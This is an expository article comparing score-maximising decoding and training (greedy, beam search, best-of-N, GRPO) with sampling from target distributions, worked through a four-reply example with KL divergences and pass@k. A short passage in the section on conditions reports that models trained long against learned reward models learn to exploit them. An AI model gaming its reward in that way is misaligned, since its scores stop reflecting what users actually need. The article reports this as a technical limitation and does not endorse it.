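# Maximising a Proxy of User Acceptability versus Sampling from a Target Distribution in Language-Model Generation

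## Acceptability, proxies and target distributions

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Generating a reply, a summary or a proof also requires a rule for turning those probabilities into text. Designers of these rules have pursued two aims. One is to find the single output that scores highest on some measure of quality. The other is to sample outputs from a chosen probability distribution, usually one that makes better outputs more likely than worse ones.

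Whether a model maximises or samples hardly matters for many requests, such as one for the capital of Peru, which has only one useful answer. But if a person asks ten times for a name for a new café, a perfect maximiser gives the same name every time, while a perfect sampler gives a range of names in which the better ones appear more often. Developers face the same choice in training, where they adjust a model either to raise a score or to match a distribution, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

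### The probability of a whole output

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each position the model computes one real number per token, the token's logit. A function called the softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which leaves positive numbers that sum to one: the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole output y = (y₁, …, y_T) for a prompt x is then a product of next-token probabilities, each computed with all the earlier tokens in view:

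p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The last factor is the probability of the end marker, a token that ends the output. If "Lima" has probability 0.8 as the first token and the end marker has probability 0.5 after it, the one-word reply "Lima" has probability 0.4. Longer replies that begin with "Lima" have a total probability of 0.4.

The product matters because the distribution is too large to write down as a list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). A hundred next-token distributions are enough to compute the probability of any one of those texts, but not to find the most probable text or add up the probability of all the good ones. Much of the practical difficulty with both aims comes from this.

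Aboulalaâ also warns against reading too much into a model's probabilities. A model trained on a body of text learns how often strings occur, so a high probability means that a string is typical of such text. A common mistake can therefore have a high probability too.

### From model to generator

Aboulalaâ objects to the phrase "predict the next best word" because a language model outputs a whole distribution over possible next tokens, and choosing one is a separate decision. A decoding method makes that decision by reshaping the distribution and then drawing a token from the result.

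Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it always picks the most probable token. Temperature is a gentler adjustment that divides every logit by T before the softmax, so values of T below one make likely tokens likelier. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. A sampler commonly applies temperature, top-k and top-p in that order. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives the settings recommended for the Qwen3 model when it reasons before answering, which are a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Only sampling with T at one and no cutoff reproduces the model's own distribution exactly.

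Greedy decoding does not reliably find the mode, the single most probable output. Suppose a reply opens with "It" with probability 0.6 and "They" with probability 0.4. Five endings can follow "It", each with probability 0.2, while one ending follows "They" with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "It" and produces an output with probability 0.12, although the reply that opens with "They" and takes that ending has probability 0.36.

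*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, uses "generator" to mean the whole procedure for producing an output. A generator is a function that takes a prompt, a model and any further settings, and gives a probability distribution over outputs. A deterministic procedure is a generator whose distribution puts all its weight on one output. A program that calls the model many times is also a generator. One example is best-of-N, which draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score.

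Decoding settings can matter a good deal. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested models that write short programs. For one of them, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt at each problem and 0.8 with a hundred. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reported that a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight reached 60.6% accuracy with greedy decoding and 65.0% at temperature 0.6. The gap may well be smaller for a model not degraded by compression, because this one often fell into loops with greedy decoding (28.8% of outputs, against 18.0% at the higher temperature). Even so, both results depend on the decoding settings as well as the model. Some developers have therefore made the decoder a fixed part of the product. According to Aboulalaâ, several frontier models now reject any sampling settings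 other than the default.

### Acceptability and its proxies

To decide what a generator's distribution should look like, Welleck and colleagues start by supposing that the user has some underlying measure of acceptability, A(S), for any set S of outputs. The measure applies to sets because a user may care about outputs jointly. A student may need only one correct proof, but an editor choosing a headline may rate a set of five varied candidates well above five near-copies of the best one.

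Dividing each set's acceptability by the total turns the ratings into a probability distribution, the target distribution q*:

q*(S) = A(S) / Σ A(S′), or in short q*(S) ∝ A(S)

The ideal generator g is the one whose distribution lies closest to the target, under some measure d of how far apart two distributions are:

g = arg min d(q*, g)

The first formula works only if A(S) is never negative and its total is finite and above zero. The survey leaves out this condition and defines A(S) only as a real number. Three outputs with ratings 2, 1 and −1, for example, add up to 2, and dividing by that total gives "probabilities" of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which no generator can reproduce. Even when the condition holds, the target depends on where the scale's zero is. Ratings of 1 and 3 give a target of 25% and 75%, but adding ten to both changes the target to 46% and 54%, although the user's preference between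 the two outputs is the same. Rewards that a model learns from human comparisons have no natural zero. One common remedy is to exponentiate them first, which always gives a positive number and leads to what later sections call the tilted target.

The larger assumption in the second formula is that a user wants outputs in proportion to their acceptability, which Welleck and colleagues simply posit. A user who rates one reply at 9 and another at 3 may not want to see the second a quarter of the time. Whether to accept this assumption, and for which tasks, is a large part of the dispute over the two aims.

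In practice nobody can observe A, so designers use a measurable proxy, and often a proxy for that proxy. The survey describes a reward r that stands in for acceptability and a scoring function v that stands in for r. If a user requests a program, for example, acceptability is whether the program does what the user needs, r might be whether it passes a set of tests, and v might be a second model's prediction of whether it would pass. The language model's own probability can also serve as v, and it takes almost no computation.

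Given a proxy, Welleck and colleagues sort generation methods into three classes and write each as a special case of choosing g to maximise some measure of fit between g and q*.

- **Maximising a score.** The method looks for the output with the highest v. If v is the model's probability, this is a search for the mode, which greedy decoding approximates. The measure of fit is the average target probability of the outputs that g produces, with the target taken as proportional to v.
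- **Sampling from the model.** The method draws from the model's distribution, either as it stands or after an adjustment such as temperature. The designer need not state what a good output is.
- **Sampling from a specified target.** The designer writes q* down first, and then looks for a generator that comes as near to it as possible.

According to the survey, each kind of method can serve either goal. Best-of-N, for instance, uses sampling to maximise a proxy.

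### Four replies

For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible replies, A, B, C and D. The reference model, meaning the model before any reward training or filtering, gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Reply A is unacceptable, perhaps because it is a fluent answer that repeats a popular error. The other three are acceptable.

| Reply | Reference probability | Acceptable | Filtered target |
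|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | yes | 0.6 |
| C | 0.15 | yes | 0.3 |
| D | 0.05 | yes | 0.1 |

The last column shows the filtered target, obtained by removing the unacceptable reply from the reference distribution and dividing each remaining probability by their sum. This sum is the normalising constant Z, here 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5, and it equals the share of the reference model's outputs that pass the check. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this target to train models on tasks where a program can check the answer. The target keeps the relative probabilities of the acceptable replies, so B is twice as likely as C both before and after the filter.

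If a user merely marks replies as acceptable or not, the acceptability formula gives a somewhat different target from the filtered one. Ratings of 0, 1, 1 and 1 would produce a target of one third each for B, C and D. To get the filtered target, acceptability has to equal the reference probability multiplied by the result of the check, which means judging that the reference model's frequencies are worth keeping. Kruszewski and colleagues argue for the filtered target because it changes the reference model least. Among all distributions that never return an unacceptable reply, it is the closest to the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the candidate to the reference (defined just below). In the example that divergence is 0.69 for the filtered target, 0.93 for equal thirds and 1.20 for always returning B. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the filtered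 target keeps the reference model's habits along with whatever variety it has. If D happens to be the reply that users would like best, it still appears only one time in ten.

### Forward and reverse KL

To say how far a generator is from its target, most of this literature uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and since the average runs over only one of the two, the order matters:

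Forward KL = KL(q* ‖ g) = Σ q*(y) ln [ q*(y) / g(y) ]

Reverse KL = KL(g ‖ q*) = Σ g(y) ln [ g(y) / q*(y) ]

Terms with zero weight count as zero. Amos (2026) explains in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that the names refer only to the order of the arguments, and that both quantities are never negative and are zero when the two distributions are equal.

A generator that always returns B has an infinite forward KL because it gives no probability to C or D. Reply C contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0), which is infinite, and the term for D is infinite too. The generator's reverse KL is only 1 × ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, since B is the only reply with any weight in that sum. For the reference model, the forward KL is ln 2 = 0.69, because each acceptable reply is half as likely under it as under the target. Its reverse KL is infinite, because half of its outputs are reply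 A, to which the target gives no probability. Forward KL therefore heavily penalises leaving out replies that the target includes, while reverse KL does so for producing replies that it excludes.

Writers often call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, and sometimes they overstate the contrast. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, correctly states that a reply with no probability under the generator adds nothing to the reverse KL, but then says that a generator can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". In the example, the surplus on B produces a penalty of 0.51, while the forward KL is infinite. The same paper uses Pinsker's inequality to show that each output's probability differs from its target by at most the square root of half the forward KL. The inequality also holds for reverse KL. Either divergence is zero only when the generator equals the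 target, and close to zero only when the generator is close to the target.

So the direction matters mainly when a generator cannot reach the target. Amos makes this point about model families that are not expressive enough, and it should also apply when training stops early.

Ordinary language-model training is also an attempt to match a distribution. Aboulalaâ shows that the forward KL from the training text to the model equals a constant minus the model's average log-probability on that text, so maximising this log-probability is the same as minimising forward KL.

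### Why a linear objective ends in a single output

Under the maximising aim, the survey's measure of a generator is the average target probability of what it produces. For the four replies that is

0.6 × g(B) + 0.3 × g(C) + 0.1 × g(D)

Always returning B scores 0.6, while a generator that matches the target distribution exactly scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The matching generator scores lower even though the measure is based on the target distribution.

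The expression is a weighted average of 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it cannot exceed 0.6, and the same reasoning applies to any other set of scores. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to B adds 0.003 however much B already has, so the total keeps rising until C has no probability left. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show the same for choosing a single token. An objective that is linear in the distribution is maximised by putting all the probability on the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety in reward training to the same cause.

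| Generator | Average target probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (the reference model's mode) | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Reference model | 0.23 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Equal thirds on B, C and D | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Filtered target | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.60 | infinite | 0.51 |

The first row shows a different danger. Maximising the reference model's own probability gives reply A every time, and A is the only reply the user cannot accept. Maximising therefore helps only if the score is a decent proxy for acceptability.

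Adding an entropy term changes which generator scores highest. The negative reverse KL has two parts that add together. The first is the average of ln q*(y) over the generator's outputs, and the second is the generator's entropy, −Σ g(y) ln g(y), which measures how spread out it is. The first part is linear, and on its own it would again be highest for the generator that always returns B. For that generator the two parts are −0.51 and 0. For the generator that matches the target they are −0.90 and 0.90, which sum to zero, the highest total possible. Ji and colleagues show the corresponding step for tokens. With scores of 3, 2 and 0, the linear objective puts all the probability on the first token. Adding the entropy with a weight of one makes the softmax the best distribution, with probabilities of about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035.

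The two aims are compatible when the score is 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 otherwise. Always returning B then scores 1, as do the filtered target and every other mixture of B, C and D. Welleck and colleagues note that sampling from the filtered target also maximises correctness. Maximising such a score does not determine how varied the replies are, so what a user gets depends on something outside the objective. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026), for example, has to add a tie-breaking rule to make its version of greedy decoding well defined. The aims conflict only when the score ranks acceptable outputs against each other, as model probability and learned rewards nearly always do.

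### Counting successes over several attempts

A KL divergence is hard to measure on real outputs, since it needs the target's probabilities. Where a program can check answers, researchers more often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The reference model in the example has p = 0.5, so its pass@1 is 0.5, its pass@2 is 0.75 and its pass@10 is 0.999. Nobody knows p for a real model, however, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives answers that are wrong on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n outputs for a problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

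pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

The bias appears with just two draws from the reference model. They yield zero, one or two acceptable replies with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Estimating p from the draws and using the simple formula for pass@2 gives 0, 0.75 or 1, which averages 0.625. The second formula gives 0, 1 or 1, which averages 0.75, the true value. Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent draws from the generator for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that this assumption fails when evaluators count the test cases of a single submission as separate attempts.

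A high pass@k also helps users only to the extent that they can identify a correct sample. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k samples. Their Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, but a programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no such oracle.

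For the four replies, pass@k cannot distinguish the two aims, because always returning B and matching the filtered target both have a pass@k of 1 for every k. They differ when the real requirement is narrower than the filter's check. Suppose that only D works. A generator that always returns B then fails on every attempt. The filtered target succeeds on one attempt in ten, so its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 0.65, compared with 0.40 for the reference model. For this reason, Kruszewski and colleagues, who train models to write proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, report pass@1 as a measure of precision and pass@256 as a measure of coverage. The harder theorems may be solved only by proofs that the model rarely produces.

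## The case for returning the best-scoring output

Someone who asks for a proof, a bug fix or a translation will usually read one reply and act on it. Suppose this user would rate one candidate at 9 and another at 3. Sampling in proportion to the ratings gives an average rating of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5. Always returning the better candidate gives 9, the highest average any mixture of the two can reach. If only one reply counts, a defender of sampling has to identify a benefit that makes up for the lower average.

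Maximising also requires less information, because it depends on which reply is best but not on how much better it is. Squaring the two ratings keeps the same candidate on top but raises its share of a proportional target from 75% to 90%. Needing only the order helps because developers often collect human judgements as comparisons between two replies, which reveal an order more directly than a scale. An order is not enough, however, if one reply is safe and another has an even chance of being brilliant or useless, because the choice then depends on how much better a brilliant reply is than a safe one.

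Many tasks also have a right answer that a program can recognise. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three checks: comparing a final answer with a known one, running code against tests, and confirming that an output meets a stated constraint, such as a format. For these tasks, the score comes close to measuring what the user cares about.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

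The oldest maximisers in language generation use the model's own log-probability as the score, which is convenient for search because it can be summed one token at a time. Beam search keeps K unfinished texts, and greedy decoding is the case where K is one. At each step, beam search extends each text with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps the best K.

In the earlier example, greedy decoding opened with "It" and missed the mode. Beam search with a width of two also keeps "They". One step later, it compares the five "It" replies, at 0.12 each, with the best "They" reply, at 0.36, and finds the mode. If a third opening had been more probable than "They", beam search would have dropped "They", so the method is still an approximation. An exact search is sometimes possible, because adding a token can never raise a text's probability. Once the search has found a complete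 output with probability 0.36, it can discard every unfinished text with a lower probability. Welleck and colleagues describe work on machine translation that found exact modes by combining beam search with depth-first search.

Greedy decoding and beam search have both worked well in practice. Google used greedy decoding in its 2023 report on the Gemini models, and the survey cites a study of Llama 2 models in which beam search performed well on tasks such as translation. However, very probable outputs can still be bad, and wider beams sometimes make translations worse.

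That is a problem with the score, though, and a designer can change the score while still searching for the output that maximises it. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested this on four translation datasets. The researchers generated up to 200 candidates per sentence, ranked them with learned measures of translation quality, and compared the top-ranked candidates with the output of an ordinary beam search of width five. The top-ranked candidates did clearly better on the learned measures, as expected since the method optimises such measures, but human assessors usually preferred them too. The results also depended on how the candidates were generated. When the researchers sampled from the model's unadjusted distribution, the chosen translations were mostly worse than the beam-search baseline, while top-p sampling at 0.6 produced much better candidates.

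### Best-of-N

The simplest form of this idea is best-of-N, which draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no access to the model's internals, and the compute it uses grows only in proportion to N. The score usually comes from a verifier, which estimates the probability that an output is correct, or from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like it. In one experiment that Welleck and colleagues cite, choosing the best of 1,024 outputs with a reward model was competitive with reward training.

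Each extra draw improves the result by less than the one before. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-scoring of n draws beats a fresh draw from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. With no ties, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draw wins with probability 1/(n + 1). The best of four draws can therefore win at most 80% of comparisons, and reaching 99% takes at least 99 draws.

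In the four-reply example, half of the reference model's outputs are acceptable, so four draws include at least one acceptable reply with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. Suppose the score is 1 for B, C and D and 0 for A, and the program picks at random among tied outputs. Each acceptable draw is B, C or D with probability 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, the reference model's proportions once A is excluded. Picking one of these draws at random preserves those proportions, so whenever best-of-4 finds an acceptable reply, its output follows the filtered target exactly. It differs from the target only in the 6% of runs where all four draws are A, and the forward KL from the filtered target is 0.06. A program that kept drawing until it found an acceptable reply would match the filtered target exactly.

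In 94% of runs, this procedure gives a maximiser the highest possible score, and across those runs it also gives a sampler the right mixture. It serves both aims only because it breaks ties at random. If it broke ties by model probability, it would return B in 76% of runs instead of 56%, and that share would approach 100% as N grew.

Graded scores separate the aims. Let A, B, C and D have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that the rarest reply is also the best. Beirami and colleagues give the exact distribution of best-of-N when no two outputs tie:

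P(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

F(y) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. The formula holds because the winner scores no higher than y only if all N draws do. For reply C, F is 0.95 and F⁻ is 0.80, so best-of-4 returns C with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.80⁴ = 0.40.

| Reply | Reference | Yes/no score, N = 4 | Yes/no score, N = 64 | Graded score, N = 4 | Graded score, N = 16 | Graded score, N = 64 |
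|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

With the yes/no score, extra draws only remove the remaining failures, and the mixture settles at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the graded score, extra draws keep moving probability towards D. The average graded score rises from 0.75 for a single draw to 1.71, 2.53 and 2.96 for 4, 16 and 64 draws, compared with 1.5 for the filtered target. More draws therefore give much better results to a user who wants the best reply, but beyond a certain point they give worse results to one who wants the filtered mixture.

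The distance from the reference model also depends on whether the score is yes/no or graded. Many papers gave the KL divergence from best-of-N to the reference as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which grows without limit, but Beirami and colleagues show that this is only an upper bound. For a yes/no score that half of all outputs pass, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however many draws the program makes. With the graded scores it approaches ln 20, or 3.00, as the number of draws grows, because D has a probability of one in twenty under the reference model.

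The formula for best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so raising D's score from 3 to 300 would leave every number in the table unchanged. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that also depends on their scale. It chooses among the N candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/λ). As λ goes to zero, the variant becomes ordinary best-of-N. For a fixed λ, more draws bring it closer to a tilted target, which is the reference probability times exp(score/λ), rescaled to sum to one. With λ at one, the tilted target gives D a probability of 0.29, and doubling all four scores raises this to 0.65. Aiming for that target therefore requires deciding which of the two scales is right, while maximising the score does not.

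Some scores, such as the vote count in majority voting, need no verifier. Majority voting draws N outputs and returns the most common final answer. In effect, it maximises an estimate of the answer's total probability, summed over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. This often works well for mathematics, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct solutions agree. It would fail on the four replies, where the popular error A is the most frequent output and wins nearly every vote when N is large.

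### Reward training

Best-of-N pays for N outputs on every request. Reward training pays during training instead, by adjusting the model until a single draw tends to score well. The quantity to maximise is the generator's average reward:

J(θ) = Σ g(y) r(y)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, on which the generator's distribution g depends, and the sum runs over all outputs. Nobody can compute this sum for a language model. The REINFORCE method, which dates from 1992, avoids the problem by rewriting the gradient as an average over the generator's own outputs:

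∇J(θ) = Σ g(y) r(y) ∇ ln g(y)

The step uses only the identity ∇g = g ∇ ln g. In practice, a program samples some outputs, scores them, and changes the parameters to raise the log-probability of each output in proportion to its reward. This doesn't require the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a test suite, a proof checker or a person.

Raw rewards make this estimate noisy. If every output earns between 90 and 100, each update makes the sampled output more likely, and only the small differences in reward distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline b from each reward removes most of the noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇ ln g(y) averages to zero over the generator's outputs. The difference r(y) − b is called the advantage.

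Suppose each of the four replies has its own logit. The gradient for a reply's logit is the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With yes/no rewards the average is 0.5, and the gradients are −0.25 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.075 for C and 0.025 for D. One step of size one raises the chance of an acceptable reply from 50% to 59%, and further steps move it towards 100%. B gains more than C and D because the model samples it more often. This is an early sign of the loss of coverage that can follow reward training.

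Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used descendant of REINFORCE. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline, but that network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

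If four draws are A, A, B and A, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Reply B gets an advantage of 1.73 and each A gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of B more likely and those of A less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing an output's probability, and subtracts a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model.

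For yes/no rewards, Mroueh shows that the division gives a success an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of outputs that succeed. On a hard problem with p at 0.1, these are 3 and −0.33, so training mostly reinforces the rare successes. On an easy one with p at 0.9, they are 0.33 and −3, so it mostly suppresses the rare failures. Mroueh also proves that, with the KL penalty, repeated rounds raise the success rate above the reference model's, as long as the reference model sometimes succeeds. For the four replies with β at 1, the success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.88, 0.96 and 0.99 over three rounds. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that each round finds the exact optimum, so real training will be slower and less regular.

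Laboratory results are the strongest part of the case for maximising. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model by GRPO alone, without first training it on worked examples. Each group had 16 outputs. The reward combined rule-based checks of the final answer and the format, and β was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which further loosened the tie to the original model. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%, so even after this training, a single output did not always match the model's most common answer.

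The company's next generation scores much higher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports single-attempt accuracies of 95.2% on the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, 89.8% on a set of olympiad-style questions and 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialist models for separate domains, then merged more than ten of them into one model by minimising the reverse KL from that model to each specialist. Because this final stage matches distributions that reward maximisation had already shaped, the scores do not isolate the effect of reward training.

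A single attempt can contain a good deal of trial and error. The same model scores 31.7% on the HMMT problems when it answers without reasoning first. R1-Zero's outputs grew longer during training and came to include checks and changes of approach. But the user still reads one final answer, which is the situation the maximiser's argument describes.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it trained an already strong open model from NVIDIA on one set of tasks at a time, with no KL penalty. Training on software tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software-engineering benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%, eliminating about two fifths of its failures. A separate run on single-turn requests with complicated constraints added 8.3 points on a benchmark of longer conversations, so the benefit extended beyond the kind of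 task used in training.

Developers now apply the method well beyond mathematics. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one stage of training with checkable rewards that covers office work, search, tool use, safety and chat as well as mathematics and code. Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), reports a mixed stage in which either a verifier or a reward model scores each output, depending on the task.

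### Conditions on the case

This argument depends on an accurate score. If a reward model ranked the popular error A highest, best-of-4 would return A with probability 0.94, the same rate at which it found an acceptable reply before. More search or more training would make the result worse, since both exploit errors in the score.

A verifier's accuracy matters most on hard problems, because a verifier that works well on easy ones can be unreliable when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and 5% of incorrect ones. When half of a model's outputs are correct, about 95% of the accepted outputs are correct. When only 1% are correct, that figure drops to about 17%, because the incorrect outputs the verifier accepts far outnumber the correct ones.

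DeepSeek used no learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during long training. For the final R1 model, it did use learned preferences on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports relying on programmatic checks because the noise in a learned reward could swamp the training signal. Writing, advice and many other tasks have no such check, so the case for maximising is weaker there.

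The case also depends on the user needing only one output. If the user wants several, such as a list of café names, a maximiser can search over sets of outputs with a score that rewards variety. But such scores are harder to build, and the search is larger. Choosing the best three of 100 candidates means comparing 161,700 possible sets.

Finally, the reference model has to assign good outputs enough probability for a search to find them. If half of all outputs are acceptable, five draws are enough for a 95% chance of getting at least one acceptable reply. For the same chance of drawing Reply D, which has a probability of one in twenty, 59 draws are needed, and an output with a probability of one in a thousand needs almost 3,000.

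Training has the same difficulty. If all 16 outputs in a GRPO group fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing except the KL penalty. With a success rate of 1%, this happens to 85% of groups. DeepSeek attributes part of R1's success to a base model that had already seen enough mathematics and code to produce plausible solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports that explanation. It compared checkpoints from different stages of a model's initial training and found that those with higher pass@k before reward training generally had higher pass@k after it.

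## The case for reproducing a distribution of acceptable outputs

Best-of-N and GRPO both need a score for each individual output, but some requirements concern the outputs as a group. A publisher that generates short biographies may want half of them to be about women. Rewarding biographies of women doesn't achieve this, because a perfect maximiser would write only about women. Rewarding all biographies equally gives every mixture the same average reward. The average reward is linear in the share of biographies about women, so no pair of rewards makes an even split the unique best answer.

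A target distribution can express the requirement directly. The developer specifies a distribution in which biographies of women have half the probability, then trains a generator to approximate it. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) sets out this two-step method for language models, and several later papers build on it.

### Writing the target first

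Khalifa and colleagues describe each requirement by a feature φ(y) of an output and the average value that the feature should have. The feature might be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. An average of 1 means that every output must have the feature, which is a yes/no requirement. An average of 0.5 means that half of them must. Many distributions can satisfy a given set of averages, and the target is the one with the smallest KL divergence from it to the reference model. It always has the same form, with one number λ for each requirement:

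q*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …)

For a yes/no requirement, λ grows without limit, and the result is the filtered target. Otherwise, a program finds λ by sampling from the reference model, weighting each sample by the exponential, and adjusting λ until the weighted averages match the required values. The reference model in this experiment was GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of its biographies were about women. For an even split, each biography of a woman needs 12.5 times the weight of any other biography, since 0.074 × 12.5 is about 0.926, the share of the other biographies. The relative frequencies within each group do not change.

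The two kinds of requirement can also apply together. Suppose each of the four replies must be acceptable and half of them must be C or D. The filter leaves C and D with a joint probability of 0.4. Multiplying both by 1.5 and rescaling gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. C is still three times as likely as D.

The exponential looks much like a reward, and reward training with a KL penalty could in principle also reach an even split. But this requires exactly the right bonus for each biography of a woman, which depends on how often the reference model already writes about women. Calculating that bonus amounts to specifying the target distribution first.

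### Why the filtered target changes least

For yes/no requirements, a short calculation shows why the filtered target is the natural choice. Let c be any distribution that never returns an unacceptable reply. The filter only divides the acceptable replies' probabilities by Z, so on those replies the reference probability is Z times the filtered target's. Substituting this into the divergence gives

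KL(c ‖ p_ref) = KL(c ‖ q*) + ln(1/Z)

The last term is the same for every candidate. The other term is zero only when c is the filtered target, so the filtered target has the smallest total. When Z is 0.5, the last term is 0.69. Returning B, C and D with probability one third each adds 0.24, which gives the total of 0.93 found earlier. Always returning B adds 0.51, which gives the earlier total of 1.20.

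*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) equivalently describes the filtered target as the reference model's distribution conditional on the output passing the check.

This argument is strong when the reference model is good at everything except the property in question. Meeting the requirement takes a divergence of at least ln(1/Z) from the reference model, and any further divergence is a change the requirement doesn't need. Maximising a yes/no score does not penalise such changes.

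### The distributional policy gradient

A formula for the target is not yet a way of sampling from it. Let P(y) be the target before rescaling, which for the filtered target is the reference probability times the result of the check. A program can compute P(y) for any given text, but not the total over all texts, Z. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, introduced a training method that works with P alone. It minimises the forward KL from the target to the generator, whose gradient they rewrite as an average over the generator's own outputs:

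∇KL(q* ‖ g) = −Σ g(y) × [P(y) / (Z g(y))] × ∇ ln g(y)

This is the REINFORCE gradient with the reward replaced by the ratio of target probability to generator probability. The ratio is above one for outputs the generator produces too rarely and below one for those it produces too often.

In each update, the program samples a batch of outputs from the generator and computes P(y)/g(y) for each. The average of these ratios is an importance-sampling estimate of Z, because Σ g(y) × P(y)/g(y) is the sum of P(y). The program then divides each ratio by this estimate and raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to the result.

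When the generator is still identical to the reference model, the ratio P(y)/g(y) is 0 for reply A and 1 for the others. The first step therefore has the same direction as ordinary reward training with a yes/no score. The two methods separate once the generator has drifted. Suppose that it now returns B 80% of the time:

| Reply | Generator | P(y) | Target ÷ generator | Average push on logit, matching | Average push on logit, yes/no reward |
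|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.15 | 3.75 | +0.22 | +0.008 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.05 | 5.00 | +0.08 | +0.002 |

Reward training continues to favour B, which is acceptable and frequent. Matching lowers B's probability back towards 0.6 and shifts the excess to C and D.

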